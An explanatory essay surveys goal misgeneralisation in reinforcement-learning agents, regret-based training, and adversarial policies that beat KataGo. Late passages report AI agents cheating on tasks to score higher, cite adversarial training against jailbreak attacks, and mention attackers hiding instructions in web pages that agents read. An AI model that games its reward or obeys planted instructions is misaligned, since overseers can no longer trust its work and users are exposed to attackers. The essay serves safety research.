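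### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

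This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. A raw success rate can hide this failure because the coin often lies on the agent's route. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repetition with the same amount of training, in which the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

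Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a misdirected policy from an incompetent one. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal and if it were following a simple fixed rule. In a grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. The researchers generated these paths with a program, and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. In a game like CoinRun, researchers have to judge by watching what the agent does.

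### Why the agents learned to go right

Training on more levels of this kind could not have made the agents prefer the coin, because heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earn the same reward in every such level. The inductive bias of the network and its training therefore determined which goal the agents pursued.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. Going right doesn't require recognising a coin, and the agent has to do it throughout the level anyway. A preference for simple rules, like the one that makes an image classifier rely on the background, would therefore favour going right. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, so the result was not specific to one run.

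PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, and the two shared most of their network. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the policy was also aiming for the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward.

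An intermediate step can also become the goal. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

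Sometimes even the designer's intention is unclear. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

The obvious remedy is to include some training levels where the goals differ. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents found the coin anywhere in a level after training with its position varied only within the rightmost 20%. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in one corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a large region. The amount of variety needed therefore differs from task to task, and the designer has to know what to vary.

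### What 298 maze agents preferred

A designer who can't rule out every substitute goal may still be able to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 298 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many then had a second stage of training with a different goal object, and some also had a distractor object in the maze.

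The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. The set included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. Training hadn't determined which of two objects an agent should prefer, so its choices could easily have been erratic. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess player's Elo rating, and assumed that the agent's choice depended only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Excluding near-ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

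Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. This is the opposite of the preference for the yellow gem, although both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The particular colours and shapes also seem to matter. An agent trained to reach a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained to reach a red diamond mainly sought red objects.

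Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young's predictive model, called *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates training on those. The value v of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent goes to an object when there is no other is

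P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

Simulated training raises P for the goal object by gradient ascent. An extra term in the objective stops v at a fixed level, which is 1.43 with the fitted settings. To determine which features gain value, the model uses a table K of similarities between features, estimated from the agents' choices. Let g be the list of the goal's features and h the list of another object's features. When the goal's value rises by Δ, the other object's value changes by

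Δ × (h·Kg) / (g·Kg).

The fitted table gives the following results if, for simplicity, every value starts at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

When the agent is trained on the red cross alone, about two thirds of the red cross's value comes from its shape. In the last row, red already has a high value when the second stage begins, so the agent needs little further change to pursue the red cross, and the cross shape ends up with a much lower value than in the first row. The diamond's value hardly falls, because the second stage never penalises going to a diamond.

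With one set of 57 fitted settings for all the agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.7% of pairs. The figure was 79.0% when the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. By that second count, a version that used only the last stage of training was right in 71.7% of pairs, and one that ignored the order of the stages was right in 78.6%. Earlier training therefore matters, but the order of the stages matters much less. The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the settings, though in a separate check the model fitted held-out agents almost as well.

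The study covers one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each training history. The model also needed data from many trained agents before it could make predictions, and training that many large networks would take a great deal of compute.

### Training on worst-case levels

Training can also search for the levels where the intended goal and its substitutes differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares ordinary training, which maximises the average return, with training that minimises regret in the levels where it is highest. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return.

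Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training could easily stop within that margin, so it could produce this policy. In use, the cheese might always be somewhere else, and the policy could then lose nearly all of the possible return.

A program that selects levels for high regret would choose the 1% of mazes where the policy fails, and keep choosing them until the policy learned to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal for any mixture of the available levels. When the policy can see the whole level, this follows because some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy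 within ε of it can't lose more than ε in any level. Selecting levels for low *return* wouldn't work as well, because the program could keep choosing mazes that no policy can solve.

Experiments in three maze games tested this by varying the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the substitute differed. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless this share reached around 10%, and in the third, 1% was enough. In the cheese game, all the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese with a share of 1%. The strongest method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to levels that have caused high regret. When given the exact regret for each level, it still performed well in all three games even when the goals differed in only one in 100,000 levels.

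Exact regret is seldom available, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical versions instead used the best return the agent had achieved in a level. In the game with keys and chests, an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimate missed the levels that mattered. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also can't select a kind of level that never appears, although ACCEL could create such levels if its edits could move the cheese. Regret-based training is therefore most useful when a simulator can produce a wide range of situations and the designer doesn't know which matter.

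It also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels. If the reward is wrong, a policy can score highly without doing the intended task, which is called *reward hacking*. A policy with a misgeneralised goal, by contrast, scores badly even by the reward it was trained on. In tests that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, AI agents cheated this way at rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

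### Exploitability and equilibrium play

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses many of the situations that a policy faces. The *exploitability* of a policy π measures the damage that the best possible opponent can do:

exploitability(π) = max over opponents σ of u(σ, π) − v.

Here u(σ, π) is the opponent's average payoff against π. The *value* of the game, v, is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The definition applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

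In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, v is zero. Suppose the players at a club choose scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. A policy that always plays rock wins 50% of its games there and loses 25%, for an average of 0.25 points per game. But an opponent who always plays paper beats it every time, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

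Choosing each move with probability 1/3 gives an average of zero against every opponent, at the club or elsewhere. This is *equilibrium* play, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy. An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, so no opponent can get more than v against it, however long they study it. It may win less often against weak players than a policy tailored to their mistakes.

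Go programs learn mostly by *self-play*, in which a network plays against copies of itself. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a real training run reaches very few of them. No one can calculate the exploitability of a Go program exactly, but training an opponent to beat it gives a lower bound.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

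Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary started with random weights and played fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weaker versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It could submit any position to KataGo's network but couldn't see the network's weights. When planning ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

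The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A new adversary trained against the corrected version learned a different attack. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

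Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, although KataGo beats professionals. The adversary's success against KataGo therefore comes from a specific weakness in KataGo and not from general skill at Go.

Without further training, the adversary did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. People transferred the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used ring attacks against several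 leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

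An adversary that used larger rings won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions for over a year and was searching 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick against a December 2023 version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and loses a large area as a result. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and training it took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

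For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it searched at least a little. But the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81% when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4% when it searched 4,096, so the defence gave some protection.

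KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network uses a local rule to assess whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, again at 65,536 positions per move, so the weakness can occur without a convolutional network. The researchers now consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same misjudgement is unlikely to play the moves that would expose it, but they haven't tested this directly.

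Defending against one known attack takes fairly little computation, but finding enough attacks to train on takes a lot. In the alternating procedure, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a newer method, MADRID, which might reduce this computation because it can search for situations where a policy fails without having to train an opponent. Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing self-play with training against many different opponents, or with algorithms designed to approach an equilibrium.

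Training against an opponent that keeps learning has since produced large gains in language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. The table shows how often three automated attacks succeeded against two models before and after this training.

| Attack | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
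|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |

The defence was considerably weaker against GCG, which can produce nonsensical strings of characters, than against PAIR and TAP. The training focused on readable prompts like the ones PAIR and TAP write.

### Where training did not reach

The same mechanism can explain both the missed coin and the lost ring. Training directly corrects a policy only in the situations the policy reaches during training, as in the linear control problems of Razin and colleagues. The CoinRun agent had never seen a coin in the middle of a level, so its behaviour there was a by-product of learning to reach the end.

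KataGo trained on positions from games between copies of itself. If neither copy tries to capture a large ring, misjudging the ring doesn't affect the result, so the network gets little correction. An ordinary opponent seldom creates such a position by chance, but the adversary trained until it could create one in nearly every game.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because later versions of KataGo had trained on many rings and still misjudged slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues point out that amateurs easily learn to recognise the rings' general shape, which KataGo apparently did not. The extra training positions corrected the network's judgement of those rings, but its inductive bias didn't extend the correction to all the others.

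### When average performance is enough

Most users arguably need a policy that works well on average, not one that no opponent can beat. Go players, for example, had used KataGo since 2019 for practice and to analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. If one opponent in 1,000 used the ring attack and it always worked, KataGo's overall win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner.

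A policy's average success rate in tests is a good guide to its usefulness when the situations in use come from the same source as those in the tests and a single failure does little harm. A maze robot that always goes to the same corner is still useful if the exit is there in 99% of mazes and someone can send the robot back when it isn't. The average is a much weaker guide if the mixture of situations changes, since the same robot would fail every time in a building where the exit is never in that corner.

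Even a low failure rate can be too high for a policy that acts often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. At the lowest rate in its tests, 0.8%, an agent would cheat about eight times in 1,000 opportunities.

The reply fails when someone benefits from causing failures, because they can make a rare situation common. In a tournament with prize money, every opponent would have a reason to learn the ring attack. Language-model agents face a similar problem when attackers hide instructions in the web pages or documents the agents read. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 94.3% of the time against the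 least resistant.

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 2.3% would rise to about 79% after 1,000 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent. Attacks may never succeed on some tasks, which would make the true figure lower, but an attacker who learns from each failure, as KataGo's adversary did, could need far fewer attempts.
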